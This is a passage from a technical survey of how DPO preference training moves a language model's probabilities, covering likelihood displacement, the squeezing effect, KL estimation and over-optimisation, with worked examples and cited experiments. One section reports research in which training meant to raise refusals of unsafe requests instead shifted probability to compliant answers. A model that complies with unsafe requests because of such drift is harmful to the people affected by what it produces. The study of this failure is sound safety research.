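Many policies with very different KL divergences share the lowest DPO loss, but a training run ends at only one of them. Training starts at the reference policy and moves in small gradient steps, so the policy it reaches depends on how a step that separates one pair changes the probabilities of all other completions.

### One independent logit per completion

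In the simplest model, each completion has its own adjustable number, a logit $z_y$, and its probability is $e^{z_y}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all completions. That sum cancels in the margin, so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{y_w}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{y_l}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = 0 \ \text{ for every other } y.$$

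Gradient descent raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the ratios among unseen completions never change. Their total probability can change, because probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose A is the chosen completion, B is the rejected one and C is unseen, with reference probabilities of 5%, 55% and 40%.

| Rise in A's logit and fall in B's | A | B | C |
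|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| 1 | 18% | 27% | 54% |
| 2.4 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 2% | 28% |

C gains probability at first because B loses more than A gains. Once A and B have swapped their original shares, C is back at 40%, and after that it falls below that level. If A had started more likely than B, C would have lost probability from the first step.

The starting point thus constrains the policy in a way the loss does not. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, unlimited comparisons of A with B did not determine C's probability at all. Gradient descent on independent logits ends with C at 18% and a KL of 0.09 nats, close to the minimum for any policy with the same loss. If C starts at one in a million, it ends slightly below one in a million. In this model, training always raises the probability of the chosen completion and lowers that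 of the rejected one.

But such a model would be useless for text. A summary with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ would reach 1% only after its logit rose by about 41, and training on it would teach the model nothing about any other summary. Language models can learn from a limited number of pairs because all completions depend on the same parameters.

### What one step does when parameters are shared

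Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to the parameters. A small step of gradient descent on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probability of any completion $y$ by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big\langle g(y),\; g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big\rangle.$$

A completion gains probability if its gradient points more towards the chosen completion's gradient than the rejected one's. This includes completions that appear in no preference pair. $\beta$ changes the size of the step but not which completions gain.

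For the margin, the inner product becomes the squared length of $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, so the margin never shrinks. For the chosen completion, it is $\|g(y_w)\|^2 - \langle g(y_w), g(y_l)\rangle$, which is negative if the two gradients point in very similar directions and the rejected completion's gradient is longer. Both completions then lose probability, and the rejected one loses it faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term likelihood displacement for this fall in the log-probability of chosen completions while training reduces the loss.

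### Degenerate optima and repeated words

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse DPO assuming that no completion appears in more than one pair and that each completion has its own parameter. A policy then minimises the DPO loss whenever the probability of the rejected completions approaches zero and every chosen completion keeps some positive probability, however small. The minimisers therefore include policies that almost never produce any chosen completion and put nearly all the probability on text outside the data. Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change where training ends up.

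This result covers every minimiser of the loss, including many that gradient descent would not find. If the logits are independent and training starts at the reference policy, the chosen completions gain probability. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model to show that shared parameters can lead to the bad minimisers. The model has one parameter per word and ignores word order, and it computes a completion's probability as the product of its words' probabilities. When the model trains on one pair, words that occur equally often in both completions cancel out, so only the parameters of the remaining words change.

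For example, suppose a vocabulary has four words, "the", "cat", "sat" and "slept", all equally likely initially. The chosen completion is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the cat slept". Training raises the parameter for "sat" and lowers the one for "slept" by the same amount.

| Change in the two parameters | "the cat sat" | "the cat slept" | "sat sat sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
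| 1 | 2.07% | 0.28% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 74.7% |

The margin in the last row is 6 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.44, so further training would keep moving the probabilities in the same direction.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the probability moves towards strings that repeat the word with the largest difference in count between the two completions. They also prove that an upper bound on the chosen completion's probability falls with every step. In the example, this bound drops from 100% to 0.25%, while the probability itself rises slightly before it declines. It declines faster when the two completions share most of their words. Any early stopping point is therefore a compromise between nearly identical pairs and more distinct pairs, which need longer training.

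A real language model takes word order into account, so it can learn that "sat" belongs after "the cat" without repeating "sat". But it also learns from whatever distinguishes the two completions, which can make text that nobody judged more likely.

### Likelihood displacement through similar representations

Earlier work attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, long completions or training on many examples at once. Razin and colleagues removed all three. They prompted models to say, in a single token, whether they agreed with a statement. After one epoch of supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

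| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% → 77% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
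| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to harmless variants of the chosen answer. When they meant nearly the same thing, some of it moved to answers with the opposite meaning. The results were similar without the supervised stage and when IPO, which has a finite target margin, replaced DPO, so such a margin does not prevent this shift.

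The theory in the same paper explains the pattern. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector $h$ and gives each possible next token $z$ the logit $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, where $W_z$ is that token's vector. Razin and colleagues simplify the network by treating $h$ as directly trainable. A DPO step then moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes every token's logit in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$. The step also adjusts $W_{y_w}$ and $W_{y_l}$, which helps raise the chosen token's probability, much as with independent logits. According to their first theorem, the chosen token's probability tends to fall if its vector is closely aligned with the rejected token's, or if the vectors of other likely tokens align with $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$.

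Suppose that the token vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ appreciably in only one feature, the strength of negation, with values of 1, 2 and −1. Training for "No" over "Never" moves $h$ towards weaker negation. The logits of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2 units, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. Starting probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10% become 53%, 1% and 46%. After another step of the same size, "Yes" has 86%, even though "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended. This calculation ignores the change to the token vectors, which would reduce the effect.

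For longer completions, the hidden vectors at all positions matter. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the chosen and rejected completions, the theory suggests a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition under which the chosen completion loses probability, with summed hidden vectors in place of gradients. It is an approximation because it sets some coefficients to 1. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive in practice.

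They tested the score on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked all pairs by score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen completions fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted the falls in probability. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected completion was often longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden vectors in current models have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected completion adds more positive terms to the score.

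### When refusals turn into compliance

In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO then trained each model on its own answers.

Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and the probability shifted to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs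 of two non-refusals had the same effect.

The pairs in this experiment came from the models themselves, so a mismatch between the data and the reference policy can't explain the result. A limit on KL would not have ruled it out, because moving 41 percentage points from refusals to compliance requires a KL of only about 0.37 nats, far below the ideal limit of 20 nats for rewards between −1 and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The actual KL may have been higher, because the wording of the answers can also change.

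### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the half of the update that lowers the rejected completion's probability. For a single rejected token $y_l$, this half alone lowers the token's logit in proportion to $1 - \pi(y_l)$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

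Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and a step of size 1 lowers one of them.

| Token that the step lowers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| The fourth | 95.7% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| The first | 88.6% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the common first token spreads its probability over the others. Pushing down the rare fourth token concentrates probability on the first and more than halves the probabilities of the second and third, although neither was a target. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration the squeezing effect. They say that the penalised token's probability is guaranteed to fall and that the probability of the most likely other token is guaranteed to rise. The remaining tokens only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the penalised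 token is unlikely.

There was no squeezing with independent logits because DPO also raises the chosen completion. Raising it lowers every other logit in proportion to that completion's probability, which exactly cancels the opposite side effect of lowering the rejected completion when both updates act on the same distribution. In a language model, they do so only through the first token where the two completions differ. After that, the prefixes differ, so some next-token distributions receive only the downward push, and shared parameters carry part of that push's effect to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the outcome is more complicated when both pushes and the order of tokens are considered, so their account of a full DPO run rests mainly on experiments.

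"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" reports experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, each trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. People or other models had written the completions, so many were unlikely under the model in training. During DPO, the chosen completions, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all lost probability. To find where it went, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen completions. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen completions had risen only from −130 to −90.

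Paraphrases of the chosen completions lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, although neither appeared in training. The model had therefore generalised in the right direction beyond the exact wording of the pairs, but the probability of almost every completion fell, which outweighed this gain. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on top tokens explains why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

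To test the mechanism, they ran supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected completions before DPO, so that the rejected ones would not start out unlikely. During DPO, the probability of the top tokens then rose more slowly, and that of other completions fell less. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those from the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

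*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It attributes this phenomenon to the updates against rejected answers, which make prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The two ideas overlap, but likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen completions, wherever that probability goes, while squeezing moves probability to the most likely alternative. In the experiments with "No" and "Never", "Yes" gained probability because of its relation to the two compared tokens, and it did not have to be the most likely alternative.

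### What happens to unrelated text

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH and compared the log-probabilities of several types of text before and after DPO. The margin grew by 14.45 because rejected completions fell by 26.35 while chosen ones fell by 11.90. Unrelated text, including answers to other prompts, random sentences and scrambled words, fell by 27.55, making it nearly a trillion times less likely. The top tokens rose by 5.85.

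Unrelated text lost even more probability than the rejected completions did, so this run did not approach the policies that have the same loss but move most of their probability to random text. Some unmeasured kind of text may still have gained probability, because the unrelated category covers only a few types.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen completions fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they fell by 7.33 for Pythia-410M and rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. The two 7B models differ so much that parameter count alone can't explain the variation. The Pythia figures are uncertain because an appendix to the same preprint gives a fall of 4.84 for a DPO baseline on that model with the same training budget, well below 11.90.

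Mouiche and Bahi also repeated the supervised stage that Ren and Sutherland had recommended, which makes rejected completions more likely before DPO. It reduced the fall in unrelated text from 27.55 to 20.27, but the chosen completions still fell by 12.20.

A policy that moves probability to tokens that were already likely avoids text the reference would never produce, but its KL can still be large. If the top token's probability rises from 50% to 80% at each position, and the other tokens shrink in proportion, the KL is about 0.19 nats per token. Over 100 tokens this adds up to about 19 nats, nearly the ideal limit at $\beta = 0.1$.

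### When the shared features match the reward

Shared parameters can also make up for information missing from the pairs. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features in which DPO raises the probability of the best completion, which appears in no pair, and lowers the probability of both completions in the data.

In a small example of this kind, three completions have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The trained policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives them logits of $2\theta$, $\theta$ and 0. Annotators compare only the second completion with the third. With unlimited labels and $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, where the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The second completion's probability fell from 33% to 24%, even though it won most of its comparisons. This policy is exactly the ideal optimum, and its KL of 0.27 nats satisfies the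 guarantee, so a fall in the probability of chosen completions is not always a sign of failure.

The result depends on the unseen completion being the best. If its reward were −2, the labels, the trained policy and its KL would be the same, but the mean reward would fall from −0.33 to −1.09. The features determine where the removed probability goes, and training on these pairs can't correct them because the pairs are the same in both cases.

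There is tentative evidence that language models benefit from this kind of extrapolation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the updates that make chosen completions more likely from those that make rejected ones less likely, and tests whether each set moves the model towards the answers it gives at the end of training. On prompts similar to the training data, only the updates for chosen completions clearly did. On unfamiliar prompts, later updates against rejected completions also helped shape the final answers. The paper suggests this could be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

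### When the policy class cannot express the reward

One parameter was enough in the example just given because the reward varied in the same way as the feature. But no value of $\theta$ can reproduce the rewards of 2, 3 and 1 in the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, where the logits are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. Raising the first completion above the third requires a positive $\theta$, which puts the second completion, the best of the three, below both.

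If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third completions and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the best completion drops from 33% to 9%, and that of the second-best rises to 67%. The policy then ranks the second-best above the best, although annotators who compared the two would prefer the best 73% of the time. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this is more extreme than likelihood displacement, in which the margin still moves in the right direction.

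The mix of pairs determines which way the policy moves. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between completions $i$ and $j$, the slope of the loss at the reference policy shows that $\theta$ becomes positive, the wrong direction, when

$$n_{13} > 2\,n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}.$$

If the other two comparisons are equally common, this happens once comparisons between the first and third completions make up more than about 65% of the data. At that threshold, DPO leaves $\theta$ unchanged. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, $\theta$ settles at about −0.43, and the mean reward rises from 2 to 2.17.

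RLHF doesn't depend on the mix in this way if its reward model is accurate. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for policies close to the reference, RLHF moves the parameters according to each completion's reward, weighted by its reference probability. In the example, this always makes $\theta$ negative.

The analysis uses a policy with one parameter, which is an extreme case, and assumes a large $\beta$, so it does not show how much reward a model with billions of parameters would lose. But even a model that large has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-completion pairs, so the problem doesn't disappear entirely.

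Whether shared parameters make up for the missing constraint therefore depends on how the chosen and rejected completions typically differ. If they differ in quality, and the model represents quality similarly in other answers, raising the margin also improves completions that nobody compared. If they are nearly equivalent, training amplifies some incidental difference, and probability can move to answers that are worse than both. In the safety experiment, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer generally had lower CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling.

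## How far DPO models move from the reference in experiments

The DPO loss doesn't determine a model's KL from the reference, and shared parameters can move probability in good or bad directions. Researchers therefore have to sample from the trained model to measure how far it has moved.

### Estimating KL from samples

The usual estimate takes a set of held-out prompts and samples a completion $y_i$ for each prompt $x_i$ from the trained model. Both models then score the completion, and the estimate is the average log-ratio:

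$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

More samples per prompt reduce the noise. The samples must come from the model's full distribution, because sampling at a low temperature or excluding unlikely tokens changes the policy being measured.

A DPO run already computes log-ratios for the training pairs, but these can't replace a measurement of the KL divergence from the reference. The table shows a reference policy and two trained policies that agree with each other on the probability of each completion in a pair.

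| Completion | Reference | Trained policy 1 | Trained policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Rejected | 30% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| A common alternative | 40% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| A very rare alternative | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| KL from the reference (nats) | | 0.77 | 12.1 |

Both trained policies have log-ratios of −2.3 for the chosen completion and −4.6 for the rejected one, so their margins and DPO losses are also equal. The average log-ratio on the pair is about −3.5, which can't be an estimate of KL because KL is never negative. You would have to sample from the trained policies to see that the second one usually produces a completion the reference almost never produces.

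Some published "KL" curves are measured on texts other than the trained model's own samples. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with three variants using a KL measured on the preferred responses in a held-out part of UltraFeedback. Such a curve shows how much a model has changed on those responses, but it can miss a shift towards text that only the trained model produces.

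Length affects the KL estimate because a completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 50-token summary and 50 nats over a 500-token answer. A model that learns to write longer answers can increase its KL per completion without moving further from the reference per token. If researchers cut completions off at a maximum length, they leave out the KL that accumulates after that point.

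Rare completions can also distort the estimate. Suppose 1% of a model's completions have a log-ratio of 200 nats and the rest are close to zero, so the KL is about 2 nats. A sample of 256 completions has an 8% chance of containing none of the rare ones, which would leave the estimate near zero. Each rare completion in the sample adds 0.8 nats. When a model has barely moved, noise can make the estimate negative. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* reports −0.0033 nats per token for one such model.

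*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes a less noisy estimator, which replaces the sampled token's log-ratio at each position of a sampled completion with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. In the example, the estimate would include the unusual first token of the rare completions in every sample that reaches the same point. It would still miss everything after that token unless the model sampled the token.

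### The reward–KL frontier in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues measured KL in their original experiment on movie reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews to obtain the reference policy. The task was to continue the opening of a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and provided the true reward for evaluation.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 against PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Including the other baselines, there were 22 runs. Every 100 training steps, each policy was evaluated on test prompts for its mean reward from a sentiment classifier and its KL from the reference per completion. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's reward.

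This is good evidence that DPO can trade reward against KL efficiently, but it doesn't show that $\beta$ sets the KL. The frontier combines checkpoints from several runs, so a point with low KL may come from a high $\beta$ or from an early checkpoint at a low $\beta$.

The task also suits DPO. The reference policy generated the preference pairs, so the data cover the kind of text it initially produces. The completions are short, so KL accumulates over fewer tokens. Sentiment is a simple property that a model can easily generalize from the compared reviews to others. Because the reward is available for any text, researchers can detect whether a policy has moved from the reference without improving. Most preference datasets have none of these advantages.

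However, the classifier's labels for a prompt never conflict, so if DPO fitted each prompt separately, the loss alone would not keep the margins finite. The KLs must therefore be low partly because of the limited training and the shared parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues reported win rates for dialogue during training. They saw a slight decline late in training and asked whether it was a form of over-optimisation.

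### Quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation was already known in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the second model and found that too much optimisation lowered the policy's score under the gold model.

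Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset, and the researchers measured KL on 256 held-out prompts.

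Under all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. In the runs with the loosest limits on KL, the win rate peaked after 25% of the data and then declined while KL kept growing. At the batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, the first 150 of which were learning-rate warmup. A single pass through the data was therefore too long for these runs, though developers often treat one pass as safe.

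The researchers fitted the win rates with a curve from Gao and colleagues' work,

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This curve falls back to its starting value once the KL is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more than this particular formula.

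For a given model size and loss, the final KL clearly depended on $\beta$. At the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO, and the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument for a finite target margin, though the same $\beta$ does not set the same target in both losses.

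Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate well. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relationship with the win rate overall, but not among models of the same size.

Log-ratios on chosen completions were more informative. The reference policy had undergone supervised fine-tuning on this kind of text, so the average log-ratio of held-out chosen summaries is approximately minus the forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this average and found the same rise and fall. At first, quality improved even though the chosen summaries became less likely.

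The same 2024 study includes a toy problem small enough to compute the probability of every possible completion. The researchers trained a recurrent network, which chooses among three actions at each step, on three example sequences and then on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to a few sequences absent from the training data, with similar trends at $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Three further DPO runs at $\beta = 0.1$ gave noisy and differing results. Real runs use far more than one pair, but the experiment confirms that gradient descent can reach the bad policies that the loss permits.

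### What β predicts

These results are for older models, although Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic-HH. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* includes a newer sweep over $\beta$ for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the human preference dataset HelpSteer3, with a fixed learning rate and six epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives the KL per token and the mean margin on held-out pairs for some of the $\beta$ values tested.

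| $\beta$ | KL per token (nats) | Mean margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The KL of the ideal optimum never rises as $\beta$ increases. Here it rises up to about $\beta = 0.0025$ and only then falls. The cause is the factor of $\beta$ in the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the margin, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, drops below some tolerance $\tau$. The final margin is then

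$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the gradient starts out too small to move the model much. The margin peaks when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and declines at larger $\beta$. With $\tau \approx 0.0006$, the formula reproduces the shape of the measured curve, but the measured mean margins are about a third of the predicted values. The preprint estimated $\tau$ from this sweep, so the match is not an independent test of the formula.

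Above the peak, $\beta$ predicts KL fairly well. As $\beta$ increases 120-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.3, the KL falls about 100-fold, and the product of the two varies by a factor of only 2.3. The KLs from repeated runs with different random seeds usually agreed to within 10% in this experiment, even though the loss may permit a huge range of KLs.

These KL values are also compatible with the ideal guarantee. Over a 300-token answer, a KL of 0.54 nats per token adds up to 162 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$, the guarantee would then require an average reward gain of at least 1.6. People prefer an answer 83% of the time when its reward is 1.6 higher than the alternative's. A gain that large is possible, but we would have to measure the reward to know whether the model achieved it.

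Optimisers such as Adam mostly remove the rising part of the curve because they rescale the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* calculates that $\beta$ has almost no direct effect on Adam's step sizes between 0.01 and 0.2. With AdamW, a common variant, Qwen3-4B stayed close to the reference when $\beta$ was $10^{-6}$ or less but moved clearly away from it at 0.001. A developer using ordinary settings is therefore unlikely to set $\beta$ low enough to reduce KL.

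DPO hyperparameters have changed since 2023. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses AdamW with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and describes these as standard for DPO in its setting. This $\beta$ is a tenth of the original default, which raises the ideal limit on KL from 20 nats to 200 for rewards between −1 and 1.

Papers also disagree about what $\beta$ does. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), larger values produce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the model more tightly to the reference. The derivation implies the opposite. The paper's description fits the first few rows of the table and the first steps of SGD at any $\beta$, but not the values of $\beta$ above the peak.

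### Equal losses with different KLs

The DPO loss depends on $\beta$ and the margin only through their product, so a margin of 100 nats at $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 50 nats at $\beta = 0.02$ both give a loss of 0.313. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* examines how this affects KL by comparing pairs of runs in which one has two or three times the $\beta$ of the other and a learning rate lower by the same factor. The table gives the values after six epochs.

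| Dataset and model | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 |
| | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.662 | 0.72 |
| | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic-HH, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.661 | 4.06 |
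| | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.659 | 1.33 |

The final losses within each pair are almost the same, but the KLs differ by factors of about 3 to 10. The factor of 10 is the least certain, because a KL of 0.008 is close to the noise in the estimate. On Anthropic-HH the losses happened to meet at the end, after differing by up to 0.03 earlier.

The change in $\beta$ probably explains only part of the gap. In the sweep at a fixed learning rate, doubling $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.02 and again to 0.04 roughly halved the KL each time. In the first two pairs, $\beta$ also doubles, but the KL falls to about a third in the first and a tenth in the second. The lower learning rate is the most likely reason for the rest of the gap, but its effect is uncertain because none of the pairs changes the learning rate alone.

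These pairs show that developers can't use the loss to compare runs with different $\beta$. They are weaker evidence that the same margins can go with different KLs, because equal losses at different $\beta$ imply different margins. The sweep on HelpSteer3 gives stronger evidence. At $\beta$ of 0.002 and 0.005, the mean margins were 122 and 120 nats and the KLs were nearly equal. But at 0.001 and 0.04, the mean margins were 28 and 29 nats, while the KLs were 0.35 and 0.13. The margin is thus a rough guide to KL within one experiment, and runs with similar margins can differ in KL by a factor of nearly three.

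KL can also keep growing after the validation loss has stopped improving. In the UltraFeedback run at $\beta = 0.01$, the KL reached 0.47 nats per token after half an epoch, more than half its final value. From the fourth epoch to the sixth, the validation loss stayed at about 0.52 while the KL rose from 0.71 to 0.81. On Anthropic-HH at $\beta = 0.005$, the validation loss rose from 0.634 to 0.661 after the second epoch, and the KL rose from 2.7 to 4.1.

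The two UltraFeedback runs with Qwen3-4B also differed in quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, a judge model compared their answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. The length-adjusted win rate was 49% for the run with the higher KL and 62% for the other. The higher-KL run also followed slightly fewer of the checkable instructions in a second test, IFEval. Under the ideal guarantee, its lower $\beta$ should have produced a reward at least as high as the other run's. The judge and prompts differed from those behind the training labels, so this comparison is an inexact test of that prediction, but it suggests that over-optimisation also affects newer models.

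Two levels of KL are too few to locate a peak in quality. These newer models have at most 4 billion parameters, and LoRA restricts how their weights can change, so the figures may not hold for larger models or full fine-tuning.

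## What happens on prompts outside the preference data

Most of the KL measurements so far used test prompts from the same datasets as the preference pairs. A deployed model also receives prompts unlike any in those datasets. The objective behind DPO averages over a distribution of prompts $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

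If the policy can treat each prompt separately, the ideal optimum satisfies the KL limit on every prompt that occurs in $\rho$. If prompts share parameters, only the average KL has to satisfy the limit, so a prompt that makes up 1% of $\rho$ can have a KL up to 100 times the limit. Even the ideal objective sets no limit on a prompt that never occurs in $\rho$, because the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect the average.

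DPO replaces $\rho$ with a finite list of prompts and compares two completions of each. The loss has no term for any other prompt, so it enforces neither the preference nor closeness to the reference policy on those prompts. The policy's behavior on a new prompt depends on how the parameter changes from training carry over. The earlier formula for a small gradient step also applies across prompts, so training on one pair can raise or lower the probability of any completion of a new prompt.

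### A small average KL with a large KL on one prompt

Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at zero, and receives a common prompt in 99% of requests and a rare one in the other 1%. On the common prompt, the reference policy gives completions A and B a probability of 50% each, and training raises the log-odds of A against B by $\theta$. On the rare prompt, the reference policy gives completion C a probability of 99.9% and completion D 0.1%. The feature that $\theta$ controls is ten times as strong on this prompt, so the log-odds of D against C rise by $10\theta$.

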